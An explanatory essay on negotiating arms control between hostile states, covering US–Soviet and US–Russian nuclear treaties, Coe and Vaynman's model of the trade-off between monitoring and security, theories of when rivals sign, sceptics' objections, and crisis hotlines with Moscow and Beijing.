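# Negotiating arms control with hostile states: the nuclear record and its use for advanced AI

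## What arms control between enemies is, and how often it happens

Arms control is any agreed restraint on weapons or military conduct between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The best-known examples are the nuclear agreements the United States reached with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, between 1963 and 2010. The two governments negotiated them while each kept nuclear weapons ready to use against the other, and sometimes while one was funding a war against the other's troops. Officials and researchers who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence, especially between the United States and China, now look to those negotiations for methods.

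The definition goes back to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which starts from the claim that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Both sides want to avoid a war that neither has chosen, spend less on preparing for war, and reduce the number of deaths if it comes. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), calls this the most generally accepted definition and notes that it is based on an agreement's goals rather than its content. So a ceiling on missiles, a rule about where troops may stand, and a procedure for preventing accidental war can all qualify.

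Robert Bowie, whom Krepon also quotes, defined arms control at the time as any agreement among several powers to regulate some aspect of their military capability. Two states that agreed on a schedule for building up their forces would meet that definition whatever the result, but would meet Schelling and Halperin's only if the schedule was meant to make war less likely, less terrible or cheaper to prepare for.

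Disarmament, the reduction or abolition of a class of weapons, is narrower than arms control and is one of its possible aims. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal *Operations Research*, already allowed that arms control might not shrink armaments at all. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, 1972) is an example. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, it limited the United States to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618. But it let the Americans go from 656 submarine launch tubes to 710, and the Soviets from 740 to 950, provided that each side scrapped a matching number of older launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, by contrast, was disarmament in the full sense, because the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and gave up the whole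 class.

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that people who favour arms control want different things from it depending on what they think causes war. Those who blame arms makers and military establishments want disarmament. Those who blame particular weapons, especially ones that reward whoever strikes first, want stability, which means limiting those weapons and leaving the rest alone. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means holding the dangerous state to tighter limits than its rivals accept. In the naval agreements between the world wars, for example, the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ratio of six to their ten. A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence that relations between two governments have warmed, since either may have negotiated to gain an advantage. Maurer argues that the agreements which succeeded served several of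 these purposes at once, though he examines only one case in detail, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary exchange of information or rule of conduct that lowers the risk of misreading the other side but does not limit weapons. The standard example is the 1963 hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow that let the two leaders reach each other faster in a crisis. Governments often announce such measures alongside limits on weapons, which makes the two easy to confuse.

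### Who counts as hostile

Vaynman uses "potential enemies" broadly enough to include states on good terms, because an ally may later become an opponent. The term "hostile state" is narrower and means one that plans for war with you, arms your enemies or denies your legitimacy.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union met the test in several ways. Each had plans for nuclear war with the other, and the United States funded the Afghan fighters who were killing Soviet soldiers. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and less than five years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The two sides still did not trust each other. Vaynman describes a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, three months before the signing, at which Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to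 cooperate. She suspects that this doubt helped bring about the treaty.

### What negotiators count

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to the target. SALT II, the follow-on agreement of 1979, counted silos and submarine launch tubes instead of the missiles. "Strategic" weapons are, roughly, those with the range to strike the other side's homeland.

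For most of the Cold War, negotiators limited the vehicles that deliver nuclear warheads, not the warheads themselves. Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation for the New START treaty of 2010, gives the practical reason in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Each side can use satellites to see the other's silos and launch tubes and to confirm their destruction. But the treaties stop counting a warhead once it is taken off its missile and put in storage, because neither government has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its warhead facilities. This is why the later treaties use the term "deployed" warheads.

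The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 and New START counted warheads differently, so their totals are not quite comparable. START I assigned each type of missile the largest number of warheads its owner had tested on it, so every heavy Soviet SS-18 counted as ten. Under New START, inspectors visited missiles and checked how many warheads they actually carried.

Verification means collecting evidence on whether the other side is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. Ratification is the approval at home, often by a legislature, that makes a signed treaty binding. Years can pass between signature and ratification, and a treaty can fail in that time. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II in January 1993, and both the US Senate and the Russian parliament's lower house, the Duma, approved it. It never took effect because the Duma had approved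 it on the condition that the Senate also approve a later protocol and some amendments to the ABM Treaty, and the Senate did not.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model.

### The main agreements

*U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, Masters and Baumgartner's timeline for the Council on Foreign Relations, places the US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements among the crises of their time. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds the disputes over Germany and Eastern Europe that accompanied the treaties of the 1960s. Of the entries below, only the 2015 Iran deal limited a state that had no nuclear weapons and faced six powers at once.

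| Signed or agreed | Agreement | Main terms | What else was going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and August 1963 | Hotline; Limited Test Ban Treaty | Direct link between Washington and Moscow; no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water | The Cuban missile crisis was less than a year old, and the two sides still disputed Berlin |
| July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | States without nuclear weapons forgo them; nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament | War in Vietnam; Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring the next month |
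| May 1972 | SALT I and ABM Treaty | Five-year limits on missile silos and submarine launch tubes; at most 200 missile-defence interceptors each, later 100 | The United States was at war with North Vietnam, which Moscow armed |
| June 1979 | SALT II | 2,250 delivery vehicles each | The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later, and the treaty never entered into force |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Soviet troops were fighting US-funded rebels in Afghanistan; dispute over US missile defence in space |
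| July 1991 | START I | 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads each | The Soviet Union was months from collapse |
| April 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each | Long quarrel over US missile-defence plans for Eastern Europe |
| July 2015 | Iran nuclear deal | Limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions | Washington and Tehran had had no diplomatic relations since 1980 and backed opposite sides in Syria |

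Relations were not equally hostile in every case in the right-hand column. By July 1991 the Cold War was nearly over, and the threat to START I came from the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. New START came out of President Barack Obama's attempt to "reset" relations with Moscow. The best evidence on whether enemies can agree while they are behaving like enemies comes from 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2015, and from 1979, when the treaty was signed but never ratified.

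The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also odd because its two chief sponsors were rivals, yet it mainly bound other countries. Cameron describes a worry shared by Washington and Moscow about the spread of nuclear weapons, with a West German bomb among their main concerns. Gottemoeller writes that the Soviets saw the treaty as the way to keep Germany from getting one. Two enemies may find it easier to reach an agreement of this kind than one that cuts their own forces.

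The table also leaves out attempts that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under United Nations control. The Soviet Union responded with a plan that would have required the United States to give up its arsenal first, and neither was adopted. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their offensive nuclear weapons within ten years, but they left without a deal because they could not settle what testing of missile defences to allow. The table therefore shows that openly hostile states can reach agreements, but not how often their attempts succeed.

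Where the treaties did limit arsenals, the reductions were large. Masters and Baumgartner put each side's deployed warheads at more than 10,000 in 1990, and both sides had met New START's ceiling of 1,550 by February 2018. The counting rules differ, which makes the comparison slightly inexact, but the difference is far too small to account for the drop.

### How often states reach such agreements

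Vaynman has compiled a list of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. That is roughly seven a decade worldwide, which she describes as "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". An earlier version of the data, in her 2014 dissertation, covered 1816 to 2007.

Vaynman counts a wide range of agreements as arms control, including limits on conventional forces, bans on chemical and biological weapons, demilitarised zones and treaties that ended wars. She also includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and deals that a victor imposed on a loser, such as the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany in 1919. Her book also covers hotlines and other confidence-building measures, the Korean Armistice of 1953 and the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war, though several were fighting one another a dozen years later. Her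 detailed cases go beyond the superpowers to include the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel and the Lahore Declaration, which India and Pakistan signed in February 1999, a few months before their troops fought at Kargil.

As a count of freely negotiated limits between hostile states, 225 is too high, probably by a good deal. It includes the Treaty of Versailles, which was imposed on Germany, and agreements between states on good terms. It also includes signed agreements whether or not the parties kept them. The count understates arms control in two other ways. Vaynman includes only written agreements, so she misses cases where two rivals each held back because the other did. She also counts a treaty that binds 190 countries once, the same as a pact between two neighbours.

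None of these corrections would make arms control common. Rival states usually arm as they see fit. Coe and Vaynman had already called arms control "exceedingly rare historically" in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), where they blame the difficulty of monitoring an enemy without exposing that enemy to attack.

No treaty has limited the strategic arsenals of the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, since New START expired on 5 February 2026. A few Cold War accords between Washington and Moscow remain in force, including one of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. But these deal with miscalculation and misreading, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant pointed out in *Садитесь, тройка!*, and do not limit weapons. On 19 November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their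 joint statement laid out no steps toward limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals, as a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), reported.

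## Why enemies can gain from an agreement and seldom reach one

Arms races usually leave both sides worse off than they needed to be. If two rivals each add a hundred missiles, each is about as strong against the other as before, and both have paid for the missiles. Even when arming would put one rival ahead, the other could concede in advance what it would have lost to the new weapons, and both could keep the money. Coe and Vaynman take this reasoning from the study of war and point out that arming is harder to explain than war, because wars are rare and states arm all the time. Military spending was about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016.

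Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation for why enemies seldom agree to limit arms, explains little by itself. They accept that the fear is real, since a state that holds back while its enemy builds in secret may lose the next war or have to give way in the next crisis. But a government that wants to prove it is not building missiles can let the other side's inspectors into its factories and bases. With enough access, the inspectors would catch cheating at once and their government would respond, so neither side would need to trust the other. A fuller explanation therefore has to account for why governments refuse that access.

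Coe and Vaynman argue that enemies seldom reach agreements because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy could exploit. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns what else is there and how one might attack the base.

### A deal without inspections

Coe and Vaynman model this as a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. (They show in an appendix that the results are similar when both can arm.) They dispute a stake worth 1 in every period, and the periods continue indefinitely. A moves first. It can end the game by taking a costly action, such as an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or it can offer B a share of the stake. B then chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B refuses the offer,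 conflict follows. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on arming.

That spending may or may not produce the new weapon within the period. If it does, everyone finds out, because B gains by showing its new strength. If it does not, A receives a signal at the start of the next period, which may miss B's arming but never gives a false alarm. Greater transparency makes it easier for A to detect B's arming, but it may also make it easier for A to defeat B.

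With no deal, B arms and stays closed, and A fights, arms in response or puts up with it. Coe and Vaynman note that B stays closed to avoid weakening itself in a conflict, not to hide the programme, since A already knows that B will arm.

In a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A offers B a bigger share than it would otherwise have to. If A catches B cheating, the bigger share stops. Suppose A has to rely on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Such a deal can then hold if and only if

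δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is the weight each side puts on the next period compared with this one (between 0 and 1);
- λ is the chance that one period of spending gives B the weapon;
- τ is the chance that A detects the spending when it has not yet produced the weapon;
- S is the surplus, meaning everything the two sides together save, over all periods, by having a deal;
- k is what one period of arming costs B;
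- W is what a conflict would be worth to B once it has the weapon;
- V is what B is left with if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right-hand side is B's incentive to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. S is the most A can give B for good behaviour before A would do better to walk away. B loses S only if the cheating is discovered, either because the weapon appears or because A detects the programme first.

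As an illustration, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 2 and W − V = 8. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.52. The left-hand side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.18 + 1.62τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.34/1.62, about 0.21. A detection rate this low is enough because B needs ten periods on average to get the weapon and risks detection in each of them. At that rate, B would get the weapon before being detected only about one time in three.

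The faster B can arm, the higher the threshold. If B could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2) and nothing else changed, A would need to detect cheating with a probability of about 0.61 per period. This is why a state that already has nuclear expertise needs closer watching than a beginner. Monitoring must also be closer when a state would gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero warheads needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden warheads change the balance much more when the limit is zero.

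### How inspections can destroy a deal

If A's own means of detection fall short of the threshold, B can make up the difference by letting A in. The inequality above must still hold, now with the higher detection rate that inspections bring, and with S and V adjusted for the possibility that A attacks while B is exposed. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. But an open deal must also meet a security requirement:

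1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what a conflict would be worth to A while B is open to A's inspectors, and V is what B can expect with no deal and once it is closed to inspectors again. The left-hand side is the total the two could get by breaking the deal openly, A by attacking with what it has learned and B by expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 is the current period's stake, which the two have already divided by the time B can cheat. The right-hand side is the value of the whole stake over all periods. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the stake will keep both A and B in the deal.

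The numbers above fit a case in which the whole stake is worth 10, conflict is worth 7 to A and 1 to B, and the weapon would raise the value of conflict to B to 9. The security requirement is then 2.42 + 0.9X ≤ 10, so X can be at most about 8.4. If inspections reveal nothing useful, X stays at 7 and a deal is still possible. If they reveal enough about B's defences to raise X to 8.5, no deal is possible, even if the inspectors are certain to catch every violation.

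The transparency requirement sets the minimum openness B must accept, and the security requirement sets the maximum. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, the two sides arm, though both would prefer not to. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat. A would immediately see B break out of the agreement and could respond as well as it could have without one, so signing would leave A no worse off.

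The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on the weapon and the country. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, and inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning that material into a bomb is small-scale work that could be done at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so a ban on it would need inspectors at all of them. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 Iran deal required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A closed society also has more to lose from any given inspection than an open one, because less about it is already public.

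### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman use Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion as their example of a trade-off too severe for any deal. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier work, and some of it came out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

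Recordings of Saddam's meetings show him and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons.

The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off drove Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is harder to establish. To show that thorough inspection was feasible, they cite the Iraq Survey Group, but it searched the country after the invasion, when there was no regime left to protect.

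Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one "from one source or another", so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors. Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that such inspection could work.

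Britain refused inspection for itself because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Ministers feared that if France saw this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The secrets a state most needs to keep may therefore be ones it is keeping from a friendly state. The United States had the more conventional worry that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

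Both superpowers saw this problem early in the Cold War. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but increase the risk of disclosing American secrets. The two governments discussed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but reached no agreement. The similar SALT talks succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then let each side count the other's silos without permission. The INF Treaty of 1987 did need inspectors, and it became possible once both sides had concluded that narrower inspections would expose little.

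That last change came partly because the Soviet leadership decided that its generals had been resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet strength. Officials who cite security may believe what they say or may have other things to hide, and outsiders cannot tell which. This makes it difficult to measure how severe a trade-off was, except by what people said about it at the time.

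The three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off was present in some very large arms races. This does not show that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

Coe and Vaynman name several things that could ease the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Better sensors let a state detect more on its own. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else confidential, but both sides would have to believe it was neutral. They have reason to doubt that, because the United States penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

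Another explanation is that governments seldom get as far as arguing about inspectors. The political scientist Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders must first be open to a deal, and that most of today's leaders are not. They do not feel what they stand to lose without one. It took the Cuban missile crisis to make that vivid, and nothing comparable has happened since relations among the United States, Russia and China went bad. They also fear looking eager, since a rival that sees how much they want arms control will demand concessions in some other dispute. Russian officials, for instance, may prefer to hold arms control back as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both sides know exactly what a deal would save them, so this obstacle cannot arise. The two explanations are compatible, since a government could easily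 face both obstacles, one after the other.

### Upheaval in the rival state

If most enemies arm most of the time, something must change before they sign an agreement. Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that the change is often political upheaval inside one of the states, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests. Upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. Political scientists generally expect this uncertainty to cause conflict, and Vaynman claims that it also makes agreements possible.

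She defines uncertainty in terms of two types of adversary, one strongly tempted to break a deal and one weakly tempted. An observer who puts the odds of facing the strongly tempted type at 10% or 90% has a settled view, while uncertainty is greatest at 50%. Upheaval moves the observer from either end towards the middle, and its effect depends on which end the observer started from.

A new leader makes a rival's behavior harder to predict. A state that thought its rival fairly cooperative had been relying on informal restraint, because monitoring is burdensome and seemed unnecessary. Now that it is less sure, it hedges by asking for a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A state that was confident its rival would cheat had seen no point in any agreement. Now that it sees some chance the rival would comply, it takes a risk on a deal, but only with intrusive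 monitoring in case its old view was right. Both states end up with a signed agreement where there was none before, and neither has to know whether the new leader is better than the last one.

In her book, Vaynman treats the Lahore Declaration of 1999 as a hedge. India and Pakistan signed it after a modest thaw and a change of government in both countries, and agreed among other things to notify each other of missile tests. She treats the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel as a risk taken after a war. It followed food riots in Egypt and the election that brought Menachem Begin to power in Israel. The INF Treaty was also a case of risking, signed with a Soviet leader whom American officials were not yet sure how to judge.

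Cases that end in a treaty cannot show how often upheaval leads to no agreement. Vaynman's statistical comparison of pairs of states can help show this because it includes pairs that signed none. She measures upheaval by changes of leader and cabinet, and by counts of demonstrations, riots and strikes. She uses logit models, which estimate how a factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether upheaval makes a pair more likely to sign. She uses related models, for outcomes with several categories, to test whether upheaval affects how much monitoring the pair agrees to. She controls for other influences, such as the balance of power.

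In the dissertation that the book grew out of, Vaynman found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. As the theory predicts, they led to light monitoring between states that had been getting along and intrusive monitoring between states that had not.

This evidence is about averages. Leaders change often and arms control agreements are rare, so nearly all upheavals produce none. In 2009, during the protests over Iran's presidential election, Tehran and outside powers discussed a nuclear fuel swap, but it fell through. The effect of uncertainty about a new leader is also hard to separate from the effect of what the leader wants. Mikhail Gorbachev's rivals were unsure about him, but he also made large concessions, and a simpler explanation would be that the concessions produced the treaty.

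In Vaynman's theory, the enemy's character matters a great deal, because real monitoring is imperfect and a government has to guess what the monitoring will miss. The earlier model treated character as irrelevant if monitoring was good enough. The model is therefore more useful for understanding what an agreement between enemies can contain, and the theory of upheaval for understanding when they will try for one.

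### The case that arms control fails when it is needed

A group at the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia, think negotiating arms control with hostile states is a mistake. They draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control "works best when needed least". The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France but has no reason to. It has good reason to want limits on Russia and China, but their hostility makes them refuse, or sign and cheat.

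Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order, while Russia and China want to overturn it and will not bargain away the weapons that serve that aim. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, favours talking to both governments but opposes turning the talks into a negotiation. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the case over a century and lists five fallacies, including that negotiating improves relations, that American restraint invites restraint in return, and that other states will keep their word. Dodge concludes that the United States would probably be safer without treaty-based arms control as it has practised it.

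States with opposed aims can still gain from an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whatever one state gains of the stake the other loses, yet deals are possible because both want to avoid the cost of arming and fighting. The sceptics need to show that for Moscow or Beijing the gain from more weapons outweighs that saving, or in the model's terms, that W − V is large and S is small. That may well be true of China's present build-up, but it is a judgement about one country and one weapon at one time, and it does not follow from hostility alone.

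Gray's rule is that enemies reach worthwhile agreements only after they have stopped being enemies. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good, and cite the INF Treaty as one negotiated when tension was high. A sceptic can answer that Gorbachev had already eased the tension by 1987, when the treaty was signed. Both descriptions are partly right, and they fit Vaynman's middle ground better than Gray's rule. The Americans who approved the treaty no longer saw the Soviet Union as the old enemy, but they did not see it as a friend either.

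In another version of the point, which Dodge quotes, Gray says that arms control is either impossible or unimportant. This version is very hard to test, because anyone can call a treaty unimportant once it exists. Vaynman's statistics are evidence against "impossible" but not against "unimportant", since she says outright that the book makes no case for whether arms control has benefits. Judging that requires looking at what particular treaties did.

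The sceptics' favourite example is the ABM Treaty of 1972. By Trachtenberg's account, American officials gave up defending their cities against missiles because they believed Moscow would then need fewer missiles, but the largest build-up of Soviet missiles able to destroy American forces followed. The build-up did happen and refutes that belief, but it does not show that the treaty made things worse. Dodge makes the same complaint about the treaty, but also argues that adversaries arm with minimal regard for what the United States does, which would mean the Soviets would have built the missiles without the treaty.

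The American side was less innocent than this account suggests. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American technology to win in missile defence. They wanted a system of a dozen sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved only the first phase, and that by the vice-president's casting vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to as little missile defence as Congress would fund. Later, when Congress looked more willing, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet. They did not get that, but the treaty let either side withdraw and allowed research, short of testing, on new kinds of defence (though Dodge writes that it prohibited missile-defence research). The United States announced its withdrawal in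 December 2001, when the technology looked ready.

Maurer points out that states often seek advantage through agreements, and he gives several reasons why both sides might still sign. One side may trick the other, or a leader in trouble at home may accept poor terms for the sake of a success. The two sides may also gain in different places. In 1922 Japan accepted fewer battleships than the United States, and the Americans agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan the stronger power near its own shores. Or the two sides may expect different futures, as Laird's Pentagon and the Kremlin probably did in 1972. Rivals can therefore reach an agreement while each is privately sure it got the better of the other.

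The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after cheating. Egel and Vaynman are right that Soviet violations of earlier agreements did not prevent the INF Treaty or START I, and that a treaty can yield useful information even when one side cheats. But the model works only if A stops rewarding B once it has caught B cheating. If A detects a violation and carries on as before, B loses nothing by cheating, however likely detection is. At a symposium Trachtenberg moderated, *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), former State Department official Christopher Ford said that more than ten years passed between Russia's first test of a missile banned by the INF Treaty and the American withdrawal.

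Ford does not consider himself a die-hard sceptic, and thinks arms control can be valuable when governments do it properly. Dodge is a die-hard sceptic, but she still proposes two improvements. She would attach a "red team" to every American negotiation to challenge wishful assumptions about the other side, and require the administration to tell Congress in advance which violations it expects and what it will do about each. Someone who fully accepts Coe and Vaynman's argument could support both proposals.

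## Hotlines, back channels and unofficial talks

Governments ordinarily communicate through their ministries and embassies. This is slow, and many officials see the messages, so hostile states have added other channels. A hotline connects leaders or military commanders in an emergency. A back channel is a secret line between leaders or their trusted aides, used alongside the official delegations. Unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track II, brings together scientists, former officials and other private individuals who can report to their governments but not bind them.

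### The Washington–Moscow hotline

At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter that contained much of the eventual settlement. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he offered to declare that Soviet ships would bring no arms to Cuba if Kennedy declared that the United States would not invade it. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October. The embassy translated and cabled it, and the White House had it at 9:15 p.m. The second time is probably Washington time, which would mean the letter took about eleven and a half hours to arrive.

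Two days later both men stopped relying on their diplomats and communicated publicly. Khrushchev accepted a settlement over the radio. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, told him that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not arrived. The White House released the reply publicly about half an hour before the telegram left for Moscow. Broadcasting is fast, but leaders can't use it for messages they want to keep private.

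A direct link between Washington and Moscow was proposed as early as 1958, but the two governments agreed to one only after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States put the idea forward on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted it the following April, to Washington's surprise, and the link was working by 30 August 1963. It carried typed messages rather than phone calls, which gave translators time to get the words right. Four American teletype machines, which print messages typed elsewhere, were flown to the Kremlin, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013). Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

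The agreement did not specify when to use the link, though the American proposal had suggested keeping it for military crises that moved too fast for normal consultation. Messages go straight to the head of government, bypassing the officials who would ordinarily redraft them. A leader can use the link to explain an accident, or a fleet movement that looks like an attack, before the other side reacts. Thomas Schelling, whom Miller calls the father of the idea, also thought the two leaders would need a way to stop a nuclear war if one started.

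The hotline's first serious test came in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States backed Israel and the Soviet Union backed the Arab states. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. The Americans used some of theirs to explain what their ships in the Mediterranean were doing, and Johnson assured Kosygin that he was trying to restrain the Israelis. But Kosygin kept finding that events in Syria did not match what Johnson had told him. On 10 June he threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson responded by ordering the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The danger passed when Israel finished capturing the Golan Heights that day and was ready to stop.

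Miller concludes that at this one moment the hotline made the crisis worse. That may be right, since a threat sent through the embassy might have arrived after the fighting had ended. But a slower link would also have delayed the explanations about the fleet, and nobody can say which delay would have mattered more. American presidents later used the hotline to apply pressure too. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft a message during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said he used the hotline for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

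Leaders can also choose not to use a hotline. Neither side used it in the weeks before the 1967 war, when a warning might have helped most. Once they did use it, its speed caused a different problem. Two historians cited by Miller found that the leaders did not take into account an important meeting between diplomats, because reports of it travelled more slowly than hotline messages. The hotline was probably least suited to the task Schelling cared about most, since the strategist Desmond Ball judged in 1991 that it would not survive a nuclear exchange.

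### The lines between the American and Chinese militaries

Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline in 1998, and their militaries later set up one of their own. Under the 2008 agreement for the military line, either capital can request a call or videoconference, and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. When Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance vessel in the South China Sea in March 2009, the U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Wei declined, and his ministry said the Americans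 had "not created the proper atmosphere".

The equipment works, and David Sedney, who negotiated the military line for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing followed. Fortune gives two reasons for this. China's political leaders decide slowly and together, so a Chinese general has no authority to improvise with an American one. The leaders also suspect that Americans want a hotline so they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences.

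The second reason is harder to fix because the silence is deliberate policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) points out that Beijing suspended crisis communications during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–1996, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Washington similarly cancels visits, but that leaves the emergency line open. It called off Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing on the weekend of the balloon incident.

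In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by halting calls between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea, according to South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*. Some of the silence seems to have predated the visit. Semafor's *Beijing and DC’s military honchos aren't talking, and that's worrying* reported that Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in 2023 that he had tried every month for a year and a half to reach Chinese commanders without a reply.

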